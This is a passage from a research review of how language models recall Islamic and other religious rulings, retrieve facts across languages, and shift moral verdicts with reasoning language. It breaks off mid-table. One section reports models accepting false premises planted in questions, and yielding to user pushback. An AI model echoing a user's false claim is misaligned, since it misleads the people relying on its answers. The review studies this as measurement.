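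Models' accuracy rose with the amount of scripture a fatwa cited, from 28% when the reference answer cited no Qur'an verse or hadith to about 55% when it cited six or more. The citations might help a model reach the ruling, but it is at least as likely that questions with many well-known proof texts appear more often in training data.

### Reading Arabic is not the main obstacle

*IslamicTurathBench* comes closest to separating weak Arabic from missing knowledge. Its 3,465 Arabic questions draw on 35 works of Islamic scholarship. Some include the relevant passage, some offer four answer options, and others include neither. Ten systems averaged 0.84 out of 1 on questions with a passage, 0.81 on those with options and 0.57 on those with neither. If poor Arabic were the main problem, adding more Arabic text would probably not raise scores this much.

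The three formats use different questions, so the passage questions might just be easier. For comparison, three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without looking anything up. This table gives the professors' average score and the scores of four models on the same questions.

| | Four options | Passage supplied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
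| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| ALLaM-2-34B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The models did better with a passage than without one, but the professors did worse, so the passage questions were not easier for everyone. On questions answered from memory, GPT-5.1 scored 8 points below the professors and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2 points above them. The professors answered questions in all seven fields of the test, including fields outside their specialities, so experts working in their own fields might score higher.

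To check whether low scores came from faulty questions, experts also reviewed 462 questions with warning signs, such as low scores from both leading models or disagreement between two AI judges. They corrected 112 and found nothing wrong with the other 350, about three quarters of those reviewed.

Poor reading of Arabic is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the errors on the questions the models answered from memory, though the models may have stored some of the facts they failed to recall.

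### Exact rules from classical texts

*IslamicLegalBench* tests similar material in English. The questions printed in the paper are in English with key legal terms in Arabic, although *IslamicMMLU* lists it as an Arabic test. An expert in Islamic law wrote the source questions from 38 legal texts, and the researchers developed these into 718 test items.

With worked examples in the prompts, GPT-5 scored highest of the nine models, at 67.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 31.0%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the 13 tasks.

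| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the school a book belongs to | 91.8 | 89.8 | 26.5 |
| Say whether a book covers a concept | 93.6 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| Say whether an author cites another jurist, and whom | 47.0 | 34.9 | 19.3 |
| List the conditions of a rule | 47.1 | 38.2 | 8.8 |
| Explain the reason for a rule | 77.8 | 74.6 | 34.9 |

The models were much better at explaining the reasons for rules than at listing their exact conditions. Neither weak English nor a general inability to reason about law can explain this gap. Most likely, the models lack the details or can't retrieve them. But the test is strict, because some questions ask for the conditions given on a particular page of a medieval book. A model could fail those questions and still know the rule as most Muslims practise it.

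Llama seldom knew which school a book belonged to, yet it scored 97.8%, higher than GPT-5, on yes-or-no questions about whether a book covered a concept. This is a reason to distrust the scores on those questions. The researchers built the questions from material in the books, so the correct answer was probably almost always yes, and a model that favoured "yes" would score very well without having read any of the books.

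The overall score also gives each task equal weight, whether it has 267 questions or five. One question in the smallest task is worth 1.5 points of the total, so GPT-5's 2-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 means little.

The paper argues that the models lack the knowledge because worked examples in the prompt barely helped. Its abstract says that only two of the nine models gained more than one point, but its table shows four, with gains of 1.2 to 4.2 points. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since examples show a model how to answer but don't supply a missing rule. However, examples also wouldn't necessarily help a model recall a rule it had stored.

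Another 51 items contain a false statement to test whether the model objects. In one, the model must list the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa required for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. Abu Hanifa required only six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the false statements, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%.

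Missing knowledge is probably a large part of why models accept false statements. Across the nine models, those that accepted more false statements also scored lower overall, with a correlation of −0.87. But a model that can give the right number may still accept a user's wrong one, so accepting a false statement doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

### Newer models

All of these results come from models that are now at least several months old. *IslamicMMLU* and *IslamicTurathBench* tested models between December 2025 and March 2026, and no comparable results have turned up for the strongest models of late 2026.

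Scores on the law questions in *IslamicMMLU* suggest that newer models know more: GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.2%, GPT-4 67.4%, GPT-4o 78.5%, GPT-5 83.5% and GPT-5.2 85.9%. GPT-4o's 46% on FiqhQA should therefore not be taken as a measure of what current models know. Models probably have more room to improve on the harder open-ended questions than on multiple choice, and running FiqhQA again with a recent model and a different judge would be useful.

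### Religions other than Islam

Nearly all the evidence on whether models know a religion's rules concerns Islam, mostly Sunni Islam. Searches of recent papers found no test of knowledge of Hinduism or Judaism that makes models answer from memory, though such tests may exist.

The available work on Hindu and Buddhist texts measures abilities other than recall of religious rules. *Dhara Bench* (2026) covers the Bhagavad Gita and other Indian works, but tests whether a program can find the right passage. *PaliBench* (2026) tests translation of 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture. The best models produced English translations close to those of human scholars, which shows that they can read the texts but not whether they could state the rules unaided.

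For Christianity, *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) tested 14 models on 120 scenarios about doctrine and pastoral care. It separates beliefs that the creeds settle from beliefs that churches disagree on, and penalises answers that blur the differences between traditions. This is closer to a knowledge test, but it also scores pastoral guidance, which requires more than knowing doctrine.

The broadest comparison, *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), tests the advice models give on 555 personal dilemmas written for seven religious traditions and one secular one. The religious traditions include Judaism, Buddhism and three branches of Christianity, but not Hinduism. Five models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, advised the user and then replied to one round of pushback. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (in line with it).

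For Judaism, Protestantism and Eastern Christianity together, the average was 0.10 when the user did not mention a religion. Adding one line that identified the user as a practising believer raised it to 0.55. That line contained no doctrine, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed. A one-page guide to the tradition raised the average to 0.84. Some of this last gain may have come from facts the models lacked, but the guide also made them less likely to yield to pressure from the user.

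One conversation shows that a model can know a religion's teaching and still give the wrong advice. A Catholic user asked about assisted dying for a terminally ill father. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly explained that the Church does not approve of it, described the alternatives, and scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside, and it gave a secular answer that the judge scored −1.

Kadous and colleagues used AI models to answer 50 everyday pastoral questions from the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions. The practical advice was the same across the traditions for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%, on matters such as oaths and the use of force. A test that labels norms simply as Christian, as BRAND does, will include some on which Christian traditions disagree.

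## Can a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

Models often answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, even when the translation is accurate. Some researchers think a knowledge barrier keeps the model from retrieving the fact in the second language. Others think the model retrieves the fact in both languages but with less confidence in one, so its answers there vary around the correct one. A barrier can make a model give the same wrong answer every time, which looks like missing knowledge to anyone who tests only that language.

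### From the question to the answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. When someone asks Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the work falls into roughly four steps:

1. The early layers read the words and identify "Canada" and "capital".
2. The middle layers represent the question in a form that is much the same in every language.
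3. The model retrieves the fact, still in this shared form.
4. The last layers turn the result into a Chinese word.

Llama 2 got this question wrong. Its middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but its answer was the Chinese word for Toronto.

The example comes from *Lost in Multilinguality*, in which Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) place the failure in the fourth step. They tested two older open models, Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM 560M in seven, on 2,619 facts such as capitals, continents and the religion of a named person. They looked inside the models with the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to show which words would be most likely if the model stopped there.

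In Llama 2, the right answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 12 of 32. From about layer 28, its English form dropped while its form in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, the same switch happened at about layer 19. When a model knew a fact in English but missed it in another language, the right answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong word in that other language overtook it near the end.

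To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues bypassed the last layers with a simple linear function that predicts the final layer's numbers from those of an earlier layer. They fitted one function for each language, using 25 correctly answered questions of each kind. This raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, a net reduction of only about 15% in each model's errors. A linear function may be too simple to repair the last step fully, but most of the errors could also have other causes, including facts that the models never learned.

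### Trouble with names

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found inconsistency that the fourth step cannot easily explain. They replaced only the subject of English sentences, such as "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of", with its name in one of 52 other languages. They then compared the model's most likely completions with those for the all-English sentence. Since the rest of the sentence stayed in English, the model did not have to put its answer into another language.

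Consistency still fell, especially for languages unrelated to English or written in another script. It also did not improve steadily from layer to layer. Ai and colleagues call this a bottleneck, and its position depended on the model. With names in Arabic or Tamil, the completions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model drifted further from the English ones through the layers. The 8-billion-parameter version recovered from the middle layers onward, then lost consistency again in the last layer. In two other model families, XLM-R and mT0, the gap between similar and dissimilar languages narrowed partway through and later widened.

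The researchers also measured how much each neuron, a small unit within a layer, contributed to the answer. Differences in these contributions between the two versions of a sentence correlated moderately with consistency (0.40 to 0.71 across five models). Training that explicitly matched words across languages improved consistency much more than increasing model size or ordinary instruction training did.

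Names also cause errors in newer models. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) used ECLeKTic, a test built from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 models were less accurate when the question was in a language other than the article's. Putting only the names back into the article's language recovered 60–70% of the lost accuracy.

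A model can still sometimes answer correctly when a question contains an unfamiliar name. One of the questions asks which body part of the Goddess fell at Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site. Piratla and colleagues report correct answers in almost every language, although they found the site's name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

These results are consistent with each other if a model can fail either by not recognising a name or by choosing the wrong word for an answer it has retrieved. A norm that depends on a term such as *riba* may be vulnerable to the first kind of failure. The loan norm is probably less vulnerable because it uses everyday words.

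### Removing facts from the training text

A model that answers a question in Persian may have transferred the fact from English, or its training data may have included the fact in Persian too. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, separated these possibilities by controlling the training data. They continued training a small English model (572 million parameters) on Persian text. From one copy of that text, they removed every sentence that named the subject of any of their 500 test facts.

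Each test question had one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%. The table covers only the facts that each model got right in English.

| Persian training text | Also right in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Sentences naming the subjects removed | 39.9 |
| Complete | 59.7 |
| Similar amount removed at random | 61.6 |

Some knowledge therefore transferred from English to Persian, but most did not. The last row shows that the loss came from removing the facts, not from having less text.

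Of the facts it got right in English, the model carried over 41.5% of those about globally known subjects and 25.0% of those about Persian ones. The second figure is weak evidence of a barrier between languages because it represents only about 6 facts out of 24. The model got just 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing would give, so it mostly lacked these facts in English too. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for a global one. Models may also lack knowledge of local religious customs for this reason.

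Even for subjects mentioned between 1 and 10 million times in English, the model carried over only 51% of the facts, while the version trained on the complete Persian text got 82% right.

Much larger models might transfer more knowledge between languages, and Persian shares no script with English. But *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) reports that models still cannot retrieve much of what they learn from English sources in other languages. Its benchmark pairs English with six languages, four of which use the Latin alphabet.

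### Barrier or noise?

Piratla and colleagues argue that most gaps between languages come from noise. Their main example is a question from a Hindi article, "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. If the model could not access the fact in Hebrew, its answers could fall anywhere from 1500 BC to 2024. If the problem were noise, they would cluster around 1992, perhaps within 30 years on either side.

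Two quantities describe the difference. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Together they make up the total error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

At its ordinary setting, which allows some randomness, Gemini gave answers that averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. The bias is −0.3 years. If the spread is a standard deviation, the variance is 8.4², or about 70.6, so nearly all the error is noise. Averaging ten independent answers would reduce the spread to about 2.7 years (8.4 ÷ √10) but leave the bias unchanged.

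When the researchers turned the randomness off, Gemini answered 1986 every time. The variance was zero and the bias −6, so the average squared error fell from about 71 to 36, even though the model was never right. Someone who saw only these answers would conclude that the model had the wrong date firmly stored. In the Bengali–English study of four religions, the models also gave their most likely answer, so the results cannot show whether a model would always make the same error or might sometimes answer differently.

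Most answers are not numbers, so Piratla and colleagues also define the two cases in terms of probabilities. The model has a score *z* for each possible answer *k*, and a confidence *α* that stretches or flattens the differences between scores:

probability of answer *k* = exp(*α* × *z*ₖ) ÷ sum of exp(*α* × *z*) over all answers

With noise, the scores are the same in both languages but *α* is lower in one. Halving *α* turns probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% into 68%, 16% and 16%. The most likely answer stays the same, so a majority vote over many attempts will select it. With a barrier, the most likely answer differs between the two languages, and adding more attempts makes it more certain that their majority votes will disagree.

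The researchers put each question to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times in each language. As they combined more answers, the results across languages became more similar. They estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of the questions in a mixed-language multiple-choice test showed no bias. On questions whose answer is a year, the accuracy gap between languages became statistically insignificant for three of four models.

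The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems. It is a share of all the questions, many of which showed no gap. The models' original gaps on ECLeKTic were only 4 to 13 percentage points, so bias on the other 10% of questions could account for much of those gaps. The researchers also pooled the answers from eleven languages before comparing them with the original language, which could hide a barrier in a single language. The result for years avoids the first problem, but only about 70 of ECLeKTic's questions (roughly 18%) ask for a year, so it could miss a modest gap.

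When Piratla and colleagues spot-checked questions that stayed biased, they found translation errors. For instance, one Chinese question called the Rock Basement festival "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once the question used the right name. A stable wrong answer in one language can therefore come from a translation error rather than a barrier between languages.

Their other experiment added five translations to each question and asked for a single answer. The table gives accuracy in the article's own language first, then in the others.

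| Model | Question alone (%) | With five translations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 / 49.0 | 57.6 / 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 / 58.9 | 66.9 / 63.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 / 36.3 | 39.8 / 41.5 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 / 58.6 | 65.9 / 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 / 30.9 | 51.4 / 42.9 |

The gap shrank for every model. Piratla and colleagues count this as further evidence of noise, but the extra translations could equally help a model get around a barrier between languages. The researchers left out languages that share the original's script, so the model did not simply see the original name. It did still see the question in languages where it might recall the fact more easily.

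### Thirteen attempts in one language or in several

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) compares repeating a question in the same language with trying other languages. If noise were the only problem, both should help about equally. One of the paper's tests, CLIKE, covers facts that appear in Wikipedia in all 13 of the test's languages. The model reasoned through each question 13 times, either always in the question's language or once in each of the 13 languages, and the majority answer counted. This table gives accuracy in percent.

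| Method | English questions | Arabic questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 66.5 | 43.3 | 54.6 |
| 13 attempts in the question's language | 70.0 | 50.9 | 61.2 |
| One attempt in each of 13 languages | 74.1 | 66.2 | 72.3 |

Using several languages helped far more than voting within one language, especially in Arabic. Single-language voting hardly improved on the 62.1% scored by a single attempt with reasoning. Another way of combining the 13 answers reached 64.0%, still well short of 72.3%. Many of the errors must have recurred across attempts, as we would expect if there were a barrier.

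On ECLeKTic, noise played a larger part. A single reasoned attempt in the question's language scored 44.6%, and 13 attempts scored 50.6%. When the model chose a promising language for each of 13 attempts, it scored 59.3%. Repetition added 6 points and the choice of language about 9 more, although thinking about where a fact comes from may also have helped.

One Italian question asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. The model made a reasonable but wrong guess, the University of Buenos Aires, when it worked through English, and correctly named the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish. It had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it through English.

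### Facts that a model gets right in only some languages

A simpler way to look for access failures is to ask each question in many languages and sort the facts by the results. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) did this in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, with 783 difficult questions from three tests, in 12, 31 or 42 languages.

| Model | Right in all languages | Wrong in all | Mixed |
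|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 9 | 292 | 482 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 358 | 419 |

If a model lacks every fact it missed in all languages, knowledge gaps account for 37% of the questions for GLM and 46% for Qwen. The mixed group is harder to interpret because, with so many languages, one wrong answer is enough to put a fact there. A model with a 90% chance of being right in each of 31 languages would get all 31 right about 4% of the time, if its answers were independent across languages.

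Models can also answer a question correctly in one English wording and incorrectly in another. Bandarkar and colleagues tried 11 English wordings of 250 of the questions. Qwen was right on some wordings and wrong on others for 125 questions, almost as many as the 139 with mixed results across 31 languages. GLM had mixed results on 76 questions across the English wordings and 158 across the languages. Language clearly mattered more for GLM, although 31 versions of a question also give a model more chances to make a mistake than 11 do.

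Bandarkar and colleagues then used the mixed cases to find the parts of each model that help it recall each fact. Each model contains about 6,000 small blocks called experts, and a router activates eight of the 128 in each layer for each fragment of text. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model succeeded than in those where it failed. They switched off those experts, at most 25 per question, and asked the question again.

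Switching off the selected experts removed 48.0% of GLM's correct answers and 35.5% of Qwen's. Switching off the same number of random experts removed about 5%, and switching off those linked to a different question removed about 7%. The selected experts therefore mattered for particular facts and not just for answering questions in general. GLM could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions correctly in any language, which suggests that several languages depend on the same parts of the model.

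Making the router favour these experts did not help in brief trials. The experts seem necessary but not sufficient for recalling the fact, perhaps because the model must first recognise what the question is about. It is unclear whether they store the fact or only help retrieve it. The search left out the first and last layers, so its results can't show whether Wang and colleagues are right about the final step.

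### From dates to rulings

Nearly all of this evidence concerns names, dates and similar facts. Ai and colleagues explicitly limit their work to facts that do not depend on culture. Religious rulings may behave the same way, but this is an inference. It is reasonable for plain rulings such as the ban on *riba*, which a model can learn much as it learns the name of a capital city.

There is little direct evidence. Searches found no study that asked a model about the same rulings many times in two languages. The closest result is the lower Arabic scores in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, but these could reflect either a barrier between languages or noise.

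Religious answers are also harder to mark than dates. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.51 (kappa) between people who marked answers in Arabic and English. If the marking is inconsistent, a model that answers consistently can appear inconsistent.

A stable difference between languages would also be harder to interpret for norms than for facts. A model that always dates Kreeda Bharti to 1986 is wrong, but one that always labels a norm Expected in English and Normal in Bengali may be failing to access knowledge in one language or may only have a bias toward certain labels, and repeating the question would not show which.

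Models also seem to share a good deal across languages when they make moral judgements. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared eight models in six languages and found that a model's answers resembled its own answers in another language more than they resembled another model's in the same language. It also found that yes-or-no scores mix a model's judgement with the way it says yes in each language. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), verdicts changed with the language while the reasoning behind them stayed fairly similar. This somewhat resembles Llama 2 settling on Ottawa but answering Toronto, although with a moral dilemma, the model may have no stored answer to miss.

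## Does the language in which a model reasons change its moral verdict?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can read a question in one language and reason in another. In an experiment with English and Chinese, changing the reasoning language shifted models' moral verdicts about twice as much on average as changing the language of the dilemma. A few models account for most of that difference, and some of it may come from the instruction to use a particular language.

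### Why all-English and all-Chinese runs are not enough

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model's verdicts on wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

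These two runs alone can't explain the change, because in the Chinese run the model both read the story and reasoned in Chinese. The translation may have made the parents look better, or the model may weigh family loyalty more heavily when it writes in Chinese.

Most comparisons between languages don't show whether a model understood the items differently or reasoned about them differently. The Bengali–English study of four religions changed the language of the norm, the definitions and the labels together. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four older models a 36-item moral questionnaire in eight languages and found that their answers varied, which either difference could explain.

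Li and colleagues added two mixed runs, one with an English story and Chinese reasoning and the other with a Chinese story and English reasoning. In the paternity case, the verdict changed with the reasoning language. The model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English, whichever language the story was in.

### The crossed experiment

The researchers collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took another 1,048 from CMoralEval, a Chinese multiple-choice test of moral judgment, and rewrote them in the forum's style. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit dilemmas into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese ones into English. The models then judged whether each narrator had acted wrongly.

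The study covers 13 models from 2025, nine of which completed all four combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't produce separate reasoning.

Let Y(story language, reasoning language) be the percentage of narrators that a model condemns, with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are:

story effect = (|Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)|) ÷ 2

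reasoning effect = (|Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)|) ÷ 2

Each difference comes from changing one language and keeping the other fixed. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. This table gives the percentage of Reddit narrators that two of the models condemned.

| Story / reasoning | Ernie 4.5 21B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| English / English | 54.9 | 42.7 |
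| English / Chinese | 33.7 | 40.0 |
| Chinese / English | 57.4 | 43.4 |
| Chinese / Chinese | 30.9 | 44.8 |

For Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the story effect is (2.5 + 2.8) ÷ 2 = 2.7 points and the reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5) ÷ 2 = 23.9 points. For Claude, the story effect is 2.8 points and the reasoning effect is 2.1 points.

Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and story effect of 3.5 points on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, the reasoning effect averages 6.9 points and the story effect 3.3.

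The rates that the paper lists for each model give different averages, 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Some of the published figures must be wrong. For example, Grok 4's listed rate on English stories rises from 34.4% to 53.6% when it reasons in Chinese. That 19-point rise is impossible if changing the reasoning language flipped only 12% of its verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, as another table reports. The reasoning effect is larger on average in both sets of figures, but the two-to-one ratio is only approximate.

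### A shift in the rate and a change of verdict

A condemnation rate does not show changes that cancel out. If a model condemns ten narrators it had excused and excuses ten it had condemned, the rate stays the same even though twenty verdicts have changed.

However, if we count the individual verdicts that changed, the story language matters at least as much as the reasoning language. Averaged over the nine models, changing the story language flipped 18.3% of the verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, and changing the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%.

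The two results are compatible because the reasoning language tends to shift verdicts in one direction. In an analysis of eight models on the Reddit dilemmas, 68% of the verdicts that flipped with the reasoning language went from condemning the narrator to excusing them. Flips caused by the story language were more evenly split and largely cancelled out. Li and colleagues' main result therefore concerns how lenient the models are overall. The story language matters just as much for whether a particular verdict would change.

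### Could translation explain the shift?

The design provides the best argument against translation as the cause of the reasoning effect. Ernie's rate fell from 54.9% to 33.7% even though it was given the same original English stories, question and required answer format both times. Only the instruction about language changed, so a mistranslated story can't explain the drop.

Translation could still have caused part of the story effect. The researchers told the translating models to adapt cultural details where appropriate, so changing a story's language sometimes also changed its setting. In one story, YouTube clips became posts on the Chinese platform Little Red Book, and a text message became a WeChat link.

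To find out how much the translator mattered, Li and colleagues retranslated the Reddit dilemmas into Chinese with Google Translate and reran all four combinations with eight of the models. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Story effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 21B | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.0 | 4.6 |
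| GLM-4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The average reasoning effect was again about twice the story effect, which is strong evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on DeepSeek's translations. But almost all of the gap between the two averages came from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. For the other five models, the two effects were about the same size.

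DeepSeek's translations may have contributed to the overall shift between the all-English and all-Chinese runs. With these original translations, the models condemned narrators 5.6 percentage points less often in Chinese, compared with 2.6 points less often with Google's. Li and colleagues describe the two results as close, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also argue from effect sizes, which is much less convincing. They use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Translation changed AI models' ratings of the moral values in the stories by a *d* of less than 0.025, which they contrast with observed effects above 1.6.

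The larger figure measures how lenient the models are compared with people. Reddit users condemned 53.6% of the narrators, while the 13 models condemned an average of 39.6% in the all-English runs, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points:

(53.6 − 39.6) ÷ 8.5 = 1.6

This calculation doesn't involve any change of language. For the shift from all-English to all-Chinese runs, the paper reports a *d* of −0.64, meaning the verdicts became more lenient. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.025, because 0.64 is relative to differences between models and 0.025 is relative to differences between ratings of stories. An average near zero could also result from translations that made some narrators look better and others look worse.

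The paper also contradicts its own results when it says that the Chinese dilemmas had larger effects despite closer translations. Both average effects were slightly smaller on those dilemmas.

### The language or the persona?

To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". The English instruction described a native English speaker in the same way. A model might imitate the opinions it associates with such a person, so its verdict could change because of the persona rather than the language.

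Ernie's results on the Chinese dilemmas suggest that the instruction to reason in a particular language can affect the verdict even when the model does not follow it. When the researchers told Ernie to reason in English about the Chinese versions of these stories, it never did, yet it condemned 43.6% of the narrators, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If these figures are right, Ernie reasoned in Chinese both times, so the 12-point difference must come from something else, such as the persona or the language of the final explanation.

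Six of the nine models followed the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories at least 94% of the time. In these six, the average effect was 5.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 points for story language. In the three models that complied less often, the effects were 10.7 and 3.1 points. The six compliant models give a better estimate of the effect of reasoning language, which was about 1.5 times the effect of story language in those models, well below a two-to-one ratio.

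Li and colleagues tried to control for the persona with 30 stories and three models. They compared verdicts under an ordinary English prompt with verdicts under the Chinese persona, and then under an instruction to answer in Chinese while keeping the same moral standards as in English. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the new instruction flipped fewer verdicts than the persona did:

| Model | Flipped with Chinese persona (%) | Flipped with same standards (%) |
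|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude | 11.5 | 7.7 |

In counts, flips fell from 15 to 11 for Ernie, from 8 to 7 for Qwen and from 3 to 2 for Claude. Li and colleagues label Qwen's result a genuine language effect and Claude's a mixed one, but each of those two counts changed by a single story. They call the experiment exploratory.

The control also changed two things at once by removing the persona and adding an instruction about moral standards. A plain request to reason in Chinese would isolate the persona better. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when researchers only reword the English prompt, since rewording often changes models' answers.

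The paper also argues against the persona explanation because verdicts still changed with the story language when the reasoning language stayed the same. That shows the story language matters, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning instruction matters.

The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. The models' Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. At least some of the difference arises because Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content. But shorter explanations tended to accompany lenient verdicts, and Li and colleagues can't rule out that the models deliberated less in Chinese.

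The researchers also checked whether verdicts changed less when the reasoning was similar in both languages. Overall, 19.3% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 14.5% in the quarter of cases with the most similar reasoning. When the final explanations were also very similar, the rate dropped to 2.9%. That last figure is less informative than it looks, because each explanation justifies a verdict, and two explanations are unlikely to be very similar if one condemns the narrator and the other doesn't.

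### Different values or a different threshold?

A model that excuses more people in Chinese may care about different things, or it may care about the same things and require more before it condemns someone. To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five AI models rate how strongly each narrator was guided by values such as care, loyalty and authority. They then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts:

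log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = b₀ + sum of (b × rating) over the values

P is the probability that the model condemns the narrator. Each *b* measures how much a value affects the verdict, and b₀ sets the level of severity when all the ratings are zero.

When Ernie judged English stories, the intercept b₀ fell from 0.218 with English reasoning to −0.729 with Chinese reasoning, which lowers the probability of condemnation from 55% to 33% for a story with ratings of zero. The ranking of the values by importance changed much less. Across the models, rankings in different language conditions had an average correlation of 0.88.

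The researchers conclude that the models applied the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. This resembles response bias on a norm test. However, AI models produced the ratings, and their agreement was modest for several values, especially purity.

The paper's conclusion goes further and states that reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks". It bases this on three cases, chosen because the verdict flipped and the values in the reasoning changed a lot. In one, a couple who lost their apartment to their child's medical debts are staying with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. Reasoning in English, a model blamed the sister for imposing a needless rule on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it excused her on the grounds that homeowners may set rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

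The two explanations appeal to different values. But all three cases compare an all-English run with an all-Chinese one, so they can't show whether the difference came from the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. The results from the full set of dilemmas are better evidence, and they point mainly to a change in severity.

### More languages and other moral tests

*One Model, Many Morals* covers more languages but does not separate reading from reasoning, because its prompts ask the model to do both in the same language. The first version (September 2025) tested seven open models in English, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. A 2026 revision tested 13 open models and replaced German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian.

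The revised study uses four datasets. MoralExceptQA has 148 scenarios about when breaking a rule is acceptable, and ETHICS has more than 130,000 items on subjects such as duty, justice and virtue. Both were originally in English. The study also uses 6,072 items based on CMoralEval and 194 items per language from UniMoral, a multilingual set of dilemmas with judgments from native speakers.

On the tests originally in English, models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish for 18% of the items, in English and Russian for 20%, and in English and Chinese for 21%. On UniMoral, disagreement between English, Spanish and Russian was lower, at 9% to 13%.

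The paper treats the UniMoral result as evidence that translation isn't the only cause, because native speakers supplied both the dilemmas and the judgments independently in each language. But if the dilemmas differ between languages, comparing verdicts item by item doesn't measure inconsistency. If they are the same, someone must have translated them or written equivalent versions, and differences in wording could still affect the verdicts.

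Some of the largest gaps between languages look more like faults in the test than moral differences. This table gives weighted F1 scores, with English first and Hindi second.

| Model | Duty | Justice |
|---|---|---|
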